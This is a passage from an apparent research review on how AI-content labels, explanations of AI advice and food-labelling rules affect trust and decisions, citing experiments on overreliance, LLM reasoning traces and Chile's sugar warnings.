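In an experiment in China, labelling posts as AI-generated lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points on a scale of 1 to 5 and raised the credibility of false ones. In spring 2024, researchers had GPT-4 write eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four contained correct information about food or health, and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. The researchers recruited 433 participants through an online survey platform to rate each post's reliability. Some posts, chosen at random for each participant, carried a red notice saying that the content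 "was detected as being generated by AI".

The researchers suggest that the label evokes two stereotypes. One is that machines are objective, which helps a false post that sounds factual. The other is that machines are cold and lack human expertise, which hurts a correct post that tries to explain something. Participants with more negative attitudes towards AI did penalise correct posts more heavily, but the researchers did not measure the stereotypes' effect directly.

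A simpler possible explanation is that the label distracted readers or made them less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen correct posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so either effect would move both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale and produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, the label made it harder to tell correct posts from false ones. But the study used only eight posts, and Altay and Gilardi found that labels reduced belief in both true and false headlines, so the rise in the credibility of false posts needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it.

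### What people infer from a missing label

Once some posts have labels, people may also draw conclusions about the rest. Implied authenticity is the inference that content without an AI label was made by a human or is true. An invented example shows when this is a mistake. Suppose a feed contains 100 posts, of which AI made 50, and the platform labels 30 of those. Of the 70 posts without a label, 20 are AI-made, or 29%. In general, if *a* is the share of posts that are AI-made and *c* is the share of AI posts that carry a label, then

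P(AI | no label) = a(1 − c) / (1 − ac).

With *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.6, this gives 0.2 / 0.7, or 29%. Before the platform introduced labels, a well-informed reader would have put the chance that a post was AI-made at 50%. For a post without a label, she should now lower that to 29%, not to zero. If the platform labelled only a tenth of AI posts, the correct figure would be 47%, and she would learn almost nothing from a missing label.

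A missing label can make a post more likely to be deceptive, even though it makes the post less likely to have come from AI. Suppose that 10 of the 50 AI posts are deceptive, that every other post is honest, and that the makers of the deceptive posts don't label them because they want to fool people. Before labelling, 10% of the 100 posts were deceptive. After labelling, 10 of the 70 posts without a label, or 14%, are deceptive. A reader who takes a missing label as reassurance about truth therefore becomes more trusting when the risk of deception has risen.

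The 60% coverage figure is invented but realistic. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that 58% of the AI content in its first TikTok sample and 41% in its second had no label.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested how people respond to such partial labelling. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI images. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Either label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09. Seeing labels on other images raised the rating of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

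That increase is smaller than the labels could have justified. Someone who knew the makeup of the feed would have given an unlabelled image a 50% chance of being real when no images were labelled and a 67% chance when some were, because six of the nine images left unlabelled were real. Participants did not know these proportions and could also judge the images themselves, so they had no reason to adjust by the full 17 points, but an average change of about two points hardly suggests overconfidence. The increase was statistically significant only for real photographs, which participants were right to believe more, although the study was too small to establish that belief in AI images rose less.

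*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no significant such effect for headlines in either of their experiments. They suggest that people assume by default that headlines are human-written, in which case a missing label would change little.

More worrying evidence comes from *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), in which participants judged whether news posts with human-made or AI-generated images were true. They relied on whether a label was present, and the labels did not lead them to examine the claims more closely. Once labels were in use, participants were more likely to believe misleading posts that contained human-made photographs. AI labeling rules would not require a label on such a post, even if, for example, the caption on a genuine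 photograph of a flooded street gave the wrong city and year.

Participants did not fully trust the labels, either. Among those who saw only correct labels, 48.9% still thought some human-made images were wrongly labelled as AI. CISPA, a German research centre, reports that most participants supported labelling despite such concerns.

### Which purposes a label can serve

Labels are best suited to showing where content came from. In *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images made people think that humans had played a smaller part in creating the images. They had this effect whether or not AI had made the image, so a wrong label is as persuasive as a correct one. The labels did not change how true people thought the images were. Knowing the origin is useful in itself to someone who cares whether a real person took a photograph or wrote a poem.

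Labelling human-made content as well could teach people to read a missing label as "origin unknown", which would make it less misleading. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an experiment on fact-checking in which "Verified" labels on some headlines removed the extra trust that people had placed in unlabelled ones. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, also see a case for labelling human-made content. They measured brain activity and eye movements while 30 people looked at real and AI-generated faces. Labels attracted early attention, but the measured brain responses to the two kinds of face did not clearly differ. The researchers infer that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label. This inference is less certain because they chose AI faces that people in an earlier test had recognised as artificial.

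To resist persuasion, people need to know who wants to change their minds and how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a model. Regulation (EU) 2024/900 requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to select the audience, people must also be told the main reasons they were selected. The regulation does not cover chatbots, and the Commission's guidelines on AI agents do not require disclosure of intent.

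A label about a text's origin doesn't show whether the text is true, because people can lie without AI and use AI to write accurate text. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, labelling false headlines as "false" reduced their ratings by 9.33 percentage points, compared with 2.66 for the AI label. They recommend labelling false AI content as false, which requires someone to check it. Stronger wording alone may not be enough, since "Misleading" reduced belief no more than "AI-generated" did in the German experiment.

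People do respond strongly to labels that seem to tell them what they want to know. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some of the products carried a traffic-light label that supposedly showed how well they met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Participants trusted products with a green light more than those with a yellow or red one, were more willing to use them and would have paid more for them.

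Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, without assessing the products, so that she could measure perception separately from real quality. The experiment therefore shows how much influence such a label would give to whoever awards it, but not whether it would help people choose better products. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher responded more strongly to the arbitrary colours.

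Participants also rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow light. If such labels were voluntary, a company that deserved a red light for its product could leave the label off and let customers assume the product was average.

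## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation can raise people's trust in an AI system's advice without good reason, just as Pfeuffer's green lights made people trust products more although she had assigned the colours at random. The value-of-information formula omits this possibility because it assumes that readers draw only the conclusions an explanation supports. Real readers may follow bad advice because it comes with a fluent reason. An explanation can then have negative value for them, and skipping it does not show that they undervalue it. Researchers test whether explanations help or harm by comparing how often people decide correctly with and without them.

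### Why average trust is the wrong measure

Many studies ask participants how much they trust an AI system, or count how often they take its advice, but more trust is an improvement only if the advice is good. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that makes people more trusting will usually increase overreliance and reduce underreliance. Whether the explanation improves decisions overall depends on the size of each change and on how often the AI is right.

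Suppose, with invented figures, that a clerk at an insurance company sorts claims into genuine and fraudulent ones with advice from an AI system. Without explanations, she follows 85% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, she follows 92% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. Because she has only two options, rejecting wrong advice gives her the correct answer. Her accuracy is therefore

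accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w),

where *p* is the share of the advice that is right, *r* is the share of right advice she follows, and *w* is the share of wrong advice she follows.

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Her accuracy without explanations | 80% | 75% |
| Her accuracy with explanations | 81.6% | 71.2% |
| Advice she follows without explanations | 76% | 67% |
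| Advice she follows with explanations | 85.6% | 79.2% |

She follows more advice in both columns, and the increase is larger in the second, where her accuracy falls. A researcher who measured only how often she agreed with the AI would conclude that the explanations helped in both cases, and helped more in the second.

The explanations raise her accuracy by 7 percentage points when the AI's advice is right and lower it by 20 when the advice is wrong, so they help overall only if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time (20/27). If it were right 95% of the time, they would raise her overall accuracy from about 84% to 89%. But she would still accept most of the wrong advice, and an honest customer flagged by mistake would have less protection than without the explanations.

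The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt some early findings that explanations improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) pointed out that studies reporting a benefit usually involved AI that was much more accurate than people, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would improve their decisions. Its experiments instead used tasks on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate, and found that explanations increased reliance on the AI even when it was wrong.

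A figure for overreliance is not enough by itself either. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports a study in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. How much accuracy they lost depends on how often the AI was wrong and on what they would have answered alone. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) offers a fuller measure. Participants answered 46.1% of questions correctly with advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the model had it. Overreliance and underreliance together account for the 16-point gap.

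Questionnaires can't replace such counts. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants' own ratings did not predict how well they did on decision-making tasks.

### Clear models and empty reasons

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight features, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Others saw only its predictions. The researchers built the models so that all of them predicted the same price for any given apartment and only the presentation differed.

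Participants who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, whereas Bell and colleagues' participants understood simple models no better than opaque ones. But their better understanding of the model didn't lead those who saw the formula to follow its good predictions more closely. Two of the twelve apartments in the first experiment were odd, for example with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model misjudged them badly. Participants who could see the formula corrected these errors less than those who couldn't.

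The likely reason is that the formula gave them too much to look at. It did no harm in two cases where something else had drawn people's attention to the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. In the third, people estimated the price themselves before seeing the model.

Explaining single predictions has a similar record. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes an experiment, published by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues in 2021, in which people predicted whether offenders would reoffend and how much strangers earned. Seeing the AI's prediction made them more accurate, but adding an explanation of which inputs had influenced that prediction made no further difference.

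Explanations with no content, which psychologists call "placebic", can still persuade people. A bank might write, for example, that its system recommended a refusal "because its analysis favoured refusal". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that the mere presence of an apparent explanation can create trust in AI, even when its content is random and unrelated to the output. This is another reason not to judge explanations by the trust they produce, because a company could pass that test with a sentence that tells its customers nothing.

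### Explanations written by language models

Early explanation tools produced charts and lists of factors. A language model can write a paragraph of plausible reasons for any answer, but those reasons may not describe how the model reached it. Such misleading explanations can keep people trusting wrong answers.

Three of the researchers behind the 2021 experiment returned to the question with a language model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether pupils would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction by GPT-4o, a current OpenAI model when the researchers used it in March 2025. A quarter of the participants saw only these, while the rest also saw an explanation that the model had written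 in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once it was complete, which made it hard to skip.

None of the explanations detectably changed how often people were right. Participants followed the AI more often when it gave neutral reasons than when it gave none, but a good part of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The model was right about 67% to 76% of the time, close to the clerk's break-even point of 74%, so it is not surprising that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Extreme persuasion didn't increase reliance further, and it slowed people down. About 23% of participants beat the AI's own accuracy after reading persuasive explanations, compared with about 31% after reading neutral ones or none, but this difference could be due to chance.

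In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could follow an explanation but mostly could not work out the answer themselves. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and showed them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges. Each problem came with an answer by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned $0.25 for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

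A fifth of the participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards an answer, or a summary of that trace. The remaining two groups read an explanation written afterwards. One group's explanation gave only reasons for the answer, and the other's gave reasons for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
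|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures support a milder conclusion than the one they draw. They conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. How well people told them apart is measured by the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. That difference was larger with every kind of explanation than with none, and it was as large with the trace as with the two-sided explanation. The one-sided explanation made people accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones.

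Participants who saw explanations did better even on the researchers' own measure, false trust, which is the share of wrong answers among those a participant accepted. False trust was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer, 43.9% for those who read one-sided reasons and 40.9% for those who read both sides.

The two-sided explanation still shows the most promise for reducing overreliance, since it lowered the acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9%. But this result is fragile. Each group of 25 people judged only 100 wrong answers in total, so chance alone could easily produce a seven-point difference between two groups. A bank could ask a model to argue against its own recommendation at almost no cost, although a loan officer would then have twice as much to read.

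### Visible chains of reasoning

Lack and colleagues object to reasoning traces on more general grounds. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human thought and so lead users to see the system as something that can reason. Users defer to the system when they also believe it knows more than they do; resembling a human isn't enough, since people don't defer to every human. Decades of publicity about machines outperforming doctors have encouraged this belief. Users may then trust the system on tasks it doesn't do well because it does a narrow task well. Because a trace may not reflect the process that produced the answer, Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking models for their reasons at all.

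They argue this but did not test it, and the experiment by Palod and colleagues only partly supports it. Participants who saw a trace accepted about as many wrong answers as those who saw none. In just 56.5% of cases, they rated the trace as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided explanation was rated highest, at 83%, even though a different model had written it afterwards and it had played no part in the AI's reasoning.

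However, participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and only 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. They judged more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful, because most of those answers were wrong. A rambling or confusing trace seems to have worked as a warning. Several of the largest AI companies show users a summary instead of the full trace, and a tidy summary may remove that warning. Participants who saw summaries were somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who saw full traces, but the groups were too small for this difference to be conclusive.

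### Professionals and newcomers

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment that bears on whether knowing a subject well helps people resist a bad argument about it. 228 people screened 48 projects that had entered a global health competition run by MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social ventures. One group worked alone, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each project, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

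Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. The rationales increased compliance but did not further improve decisions, and they appeared to lead screeners to reject more of the unconventional projects with high potential.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a later version of the study as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly rejects bad advice. Screeners who read the rationales turned down more projects that an independent panel of experts had wanted to advance. The two versions differ on whether screeners with rationales did better than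 those without AI, but neither found that adding rationales to the recommendations helped. Both also depend on the panel having judged the projects correctly, which is hard to know at such an early stage.

Wright describes all 228 screeners as experienced, but according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were community volunteers without special expertise. This mix makes the study more useful because the two groups can be compared. Lane (2025) reported similar effects for experts and non-experts in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier summary of the experiment, so knowing the field apparently gave no special protection.

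Screeners judged each project by several criteria, some objective and some subjective. They followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on the subjective criteria when it gave a rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference on the objective ones. Mouse-movement records also showed that screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's objections on objective criteria overrode it more often, particularly if they had a rationale. A plausible reason is that a screener can compare an objective claim with the application but has nothing to check a subjective one against.

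Professionals may also read explanations instead of checking the case itself. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a tool that suggests changes to hospital shift plans. Participants welcomed the explanations, and several said these made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet the explanations did not significantly change how much advice participants accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. A planner who looks less at the plan has less chance of noticing what the explanation leaves out.

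Familiarity with AI may help more than familiarity with the subject. In Spillner and colleagues' dropout experiment, participants with no experience of AI who read an explanation in sentences switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong and they were right (73.3% of cases) as when it was right and they were wrong (76.7%). Among those with experience of AI, the figures were 36.9% and 51.1%.

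Experienced participants were better than newcomers at telling good advice from bad, with a difference of 14 points compared with 3. But the difference was also 14 points across all participants and kinds of explanation combined. The written explanations therefore seem to have misled newcomers without doing much for anyone else. These comparisons rest on small subgroups that the researchers examined only after collecting the data. If the results hold up, they matter for laws that entitle everyone to an explanation, since a refused applicant is more likely than the bank's staff to be a newcomer.

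### Explanations that people can check

The most encouraging result comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 got six right and four wrong. One group of 20 saw only ChatGPT-5's answers. Other groups also saw the model's explanation, an explanation by a human expert, or the probability the model gave to each option.

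Participants who read the AI's explanation answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They followed more of its right answers (89.2% versus 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% versus 27.5%). They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. So an explanation can reduce both overreliance and underreliance, although these participants still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

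The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

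A likely reason for the contrast is that some explanations take more effort to check than others. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but anyone told that the answer is 83 × 97 can confirm it in seconds. An explanation is most useful when it likewise makes the answer much easier to verify than to find. Palod and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help people outperform the AI and stressed the importance of verifiability. A reader can check a logical argument by comparing each step with the text of the question, but to check a verbal description of a visual pattern, she has to study the pattern again, which is much of the work of solving the puzzle.

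Checking can't fully explain the benefit, because the experts' explanations dealt with the same kind of logic question and brought participants only to 55.5%. Participants found the model's explanations clearer. The model's explanations may also have been less convincing for its wrong answers than for its right ones, which would have given participants a clue about which answers to trust. With 20 people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

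Another way to make checking easier is to put the evidence next to the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI verdict of true or false, how certain the system was, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. Some also read an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

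Participants used 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. Nearly everyone opened at least some of the evidence. In earlier studies, which put the evidence behind a link to another site, people clicked in only 10% to 28% of cases. Explanations reduced how often participants opened all the documents, from 83% of the time to a little over half. But participants could go back to the evidence when an explanation seemed weak, and one reported spotting "errors in the AI's logic" by reading the explanations.

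These figures probably overstate how careful people would be at work. Participants could choose "Do more research" without having to do any, whereas a journalist on deadline would have to spend time on it. Warren and colleagues also told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable, so the experiment tested whether people compare a verdict with its evidence, not whether they can recognise bad evidence.

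The Vienna loan applicant can check an explanation more easily than most participants in these experiments could. If the bank's explanation names the debt that she repaid, she needs only an old bank statement to see the mistake. The loan officer doesn't have that statement and may find the same explanation convincing. A list of general factors, like those in the Polish banks' replies, gives the applicant nothing to check. The experiments can't confirm this directly, because their participants judged exam answers, news claims and other people's cases rather than refusals they had received themselves.

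### Thinking before seeing the advice

If people accept advice because it saves them effort, designers can make them put in the effort first, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. In the simplest version, users give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Spillner and colleagues report that in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, three such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Spillner's team also describes a large study by Green and Chen in which people and AI performed better together when people decided first.

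Answering before seeing the AI's answer can also lead people to reject good advice. Everyone in Spillner and colleagues' analysis had answered first. When the AI disagreed with them, 34% switched to its answer if the AI was wrong, but only 48% switched if it was right. The longer people had thought about their first answer, the less willing they were to give it up. The researchers wonder whether forcing people to commit early merely replaces overreliance with underreliance.

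As with the clerk, if the AI is usually right, a design that makes people reluctant to change their answers will cause more mistakes than it prevents. The company would do better to reserve it for cases where the AI is uncertain or a mistake would be serious. The apartment experiments suggest a less demanding option. A short message that a case was unusual was enough to remove the harm the formula had caused, without requiring anyone to commit to a price.

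Users are unlikely to ask for designs that protect them from bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues' participants liked the forcing designs less than the plain explanations, even though the forcing designs protected them better. Palod and colleagues' participants rated one-sided explanations most helpful, even though these led them to accept the most wrong answers. A company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to pick persuasive ones.

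## Evidence from food labelling

A cereal maker that goes by what its customers enjoy likewise has little reason to take out sugar. Governments have tried to change this by requiring food labels, and have done so for long enough that researchers can measure the effects on both shoppers and producers. Most shoppers respond only slightly, but some labels have led producers to change their food.

### How shoppers respond

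The best evidence concerns calorie labels. Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food* (2025) reviewed 25 studies, most of them in real restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets. Labels led people to choose meals with 1.8% fewer calories. For a 600-kilocalorie meal, that is a reduction of 11 kilocalories, or about two almonds, according to Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption*. The reviewers are confident of this figure, which is based on 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants. They also estimate that people ate 35 kilocalories less, or 5.9%, but they have little confidence in that result because most of the studies behind it were short and done in laboratories.

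An average reduction of 11 kilocalories doesn't show how many people used the labels. It could mean that every customer ordered slightly less, or that 19 customers in 20 ignored the label and the twentieth chose a meal with 220 fewer kilocalories.

An older and broader review found larger effects. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies of many kinds of label from 11 countries. Labels reduced intake of calories by 6.6% and of fat by 10.6%, and increased intake of vegetables by 13.5%. They had no significant effect on intake of saturated fat, fruit or whole grains. Many of these studies were not randomised, as Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018) acknowledges, so Cochrane's smaller figure is the safer guide to how labels affect the food people choose.

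The reviews disagree about whether a label's design matters. Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between types of label. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, which covers studies up to 2021, found that nutrient warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6, compared with 1.5 for traffic-light labels, which leave the shopper more to work out.

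### How a label can work through producers

Shangguan and colleagues also examined whether companies changed their recipes. After labelling, artificial trans fat in products fell by 64.3% (95% confidence interval 37.5% to 91.1%) and sodium fell by 8.9% (0.6% to 17.3%). These estimates are very uncertain and come from only three and four studies respectively. Even so, the low end of the range for trans fat is far bigger than any change in what shoppers chose.

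Sodium is the more surprising case. World Obesity's *A Meta Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* reports that labels did not significantly change people's sodium intake, although producers cut the sodium in their products. The two findings come from different studies, so they don't prove that producers responded to labels while shoppers didn't. But a researcher who looked only at shoppers would have concluded that sodium labels failed.

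A producer can have good reason to change a recipe even if few customers read the label. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sells a million boxes of cereal a year and makes €0.50 on each. A new law would put a sugar warning on the box. Most customers would not notice or care, but 6% would switch to another brand, which would cost the company €30,000 a year. A recipe with less sugar would avoid the warning and cost an extra €0.02 a box, or €20,000 a year, so the company would change the recipe.

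In general, let *r* be the share of customers who would leave because of the label, *m* the profit on each box and *k* the extra cost of the new recipe per box. For each box it now sells, the company expects to earn (1 − r)m if it keeps the recipe and m − k if it changes it. Changing the recipe pays if

m − k > (1 − r)m, or equivalently r × m > k.

With these figures, the company changes the recipe if it expects to lose more than 4% of its customers.

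Suppose a box contains 100 grams of sugar under the old recipe and 80 under the new one, while the rival brand contains 60. If the company had kept its recipe, customers who buy 60,000 boxes a year would have switched to the rival and avoided 2.4 tonnes of sugar a year. The new recipe removes 20 tonnes a year, 94% of it from boxes bought by people who would have ignored the warning. The new box carries no warning, so a survey could not measure how many shoppers read it.

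Shoppers undervalue food labels in the social sense. A shopper who avoids sugary cereal gives its maker a reason to improve it for everybody, but she has no reason to count that benefit when she decides how closely to read the label. The label therefore does more good than shoppers' own interest in it suggests. This wider benefit still depends on some shoppers reading the label, or at least on the producer expecting them to. If only 3% of customers would stop buying the cereal, the company keeps its old recipe and its other customers gain nothing.

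### Purchases and recipes in Chile

The clearest evidence of both responses in one market comes from Chile. Since June 2016, packaged food there has had to carry a front-of-package warning for each limit it exceeds on sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. In the law's first stage, the limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, tracked the breakfast cereal purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers from 2015 to 2018 and compared cereal recipes before and after the law.

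Sales of cereals with warnings fell by 26.4% relative to those without. Because this figure compares two groups of products, a customer who switched between them counts twice, as a loss for the first cereal and a gain for the second. The fall varied widely between cereals. To find out what people believed about cereals that carried no warnings, the researchers surveyed 1,500 people in neighbouring Argentina. The correlation between guessed and actual calories was only 0.26. Cereals that people had wrongly thought low in calories lost about 40% of their sales relative to unlabelled ones, and the loss lasted. Sales of cereals already known to be high in calories dipped, then recovered within about six months.

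Shoppers thus ignored warnings that gave them no new information and acted on those that did, as the rival hypothesis predicts. People responded the same way to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot disclosures.

To isolate the change in recipes, the researchers calculated the average sugar content of cereals as if people had kept buying the same ones as before the law. The average still fell by 11.5%, from 21.5 to 19.1 grams per 100 grams. Of the 27 cereals that had exceeded the sugar limit, nine dropped below it, and six of those ended up between 20 and 22.5 grams. Their makers had removed about as much sugar as they needed to avoid the warning. Interviews suggested that shoppers did not realise recipes were changing.

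Barahona and colleagues then built a model of the cereal market to estimate the value of each response. If shoppers had changed their purchases but companies had changed nothing, consumers would have gained the equivalent of 1.1% of their spending on cereal. The gain is slightly smaller when companies can also adjust their prices. It rises to 1.8% when they can change both prices and recipes, although the sweeter, tastier cereals become more expensive to make and buy. The model assumes that the new recipes taste the same as the old ones. If they taste worse, customers who never cared about sugar lose something, though the researchers report that their main findings hold when they change this assumption.

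The results vary greatly between foods. *Food Labeling Policies* (2025), by Barahona, Otero and colleagues, examined everything Walmart's customers in Chile bought. The sugar in each dollar's worth of food fell by 9%, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams, and calories fell by 6%. This is a comparison over time without a control group, so other trends may have contributed. Producers changed the recipes of virtually all the yogurts that had exceeded a limit, compared with 5% of such cookies. A yogurt maker can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener, but sugar also gives a cookie its bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. The change across the whole market was smaller than the change in yogurts. *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods* cites research in which the share of Chilean products that exceeded at least one limit fell from 51% to 44%.

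Shoppers sometimes contribute as much as producers, or more. *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change* reports that new recipes and new shopping habits contributed about equally to the fall in sugar from drinks during the law's first phase. When the limits became stricter, most of the further reduction came from people who switched drinks or bought less, presumably because companies had already made the easy changes.

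### What a poll majority can show

Surveys about labels on genetically modified (GM) food show why public demand for labels should be interpreted with caution. For *What consumers don't know about genetically modified food*, McFadden and Lusk (2016) asked 1,004 Americans in September 2015 about several possible labelling laws. They found that 84% supported mandatory labels on GM food and 80% supported mandatory labels on food that contains DNA, although a DNA labelling law would cover most of the food in a grocery store and tell shoppers nothing useful. An earlier monthly survey by Lusk and his colleague Susan Murray found 82% support for GM labels and 80% for DNA labels, as Gizmodo reported.

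Many respondents knew little about DNA. In the 2015 survey, 32% thought that vegetables had none. But ignorance of biology can't fully explain support for the label, because far more people supported it than made that mistake. McFadden and Lusk suggest that instead of judging the merits of a law, people answered the easier question of whether they would like free information on a subject they knew little about. Indiana Public Media offers a simpler explanation for the earlier result, which is that people may have skimmed the DNA question because it came at the end of a long list of policies.

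Under any of these explanations, a large majority for a label is weak evidence that people want that label in particular. Some of the 84% surely had firm reasons for wanting to know about GM food, but the poll can't be used to tell them apart from people who would have said yes to almost anything. When Americans voted on GM labels in state ballots, after campaigns that gave them reasons to vote no, the majorities in the polls did not reappear.

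A survey on AI labels could include the same kind of check. Researchers could ask half the respondents about labelling pictures made with AI, and the other half about labelling pictures "processed by software", which describes nearly every digital photograph. If support for the two labels were about equal, the survey would be weak evidence of concern about AI in particular.

McFadden and Lusk also asked who should decide about GM labels. Only 35% wanted the decision to rest mainly on the views of average Americans, and the rest preferred to rely on experts. When the survey named particular institutions, 58% chose the Food and Drug Administration and 8% a ballot. These answers also had no consequences for respondents, so they deserve some of the same suspicion. But they are consistent with the experiments in which patients gave more weight to a regulator's approval or a physician's responsibility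 than to an explanation.

### Whether a label frightens people

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein opposed GM labels because of what people would infer from them. Most scientists consider the food safe, but he argued that a mandatory label would lead many people to "suspect that public officials, including scientists, believe that something is wrong" and so to avoid safe food because of a true statement. Lusk noted on his blog that he and Anne Rozan had made nearly the same argument in 2008. In *On Mandatory Labeling, with Special Reference to Genetically Modified Foods*, Sunstein's more general test for a mandatory label is whether the market fails to supply information that people need and whether the benefits of supplying it justify the costs.

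According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, some consumer and environmental groups wanted GM food labelled in order to stigmatise it.

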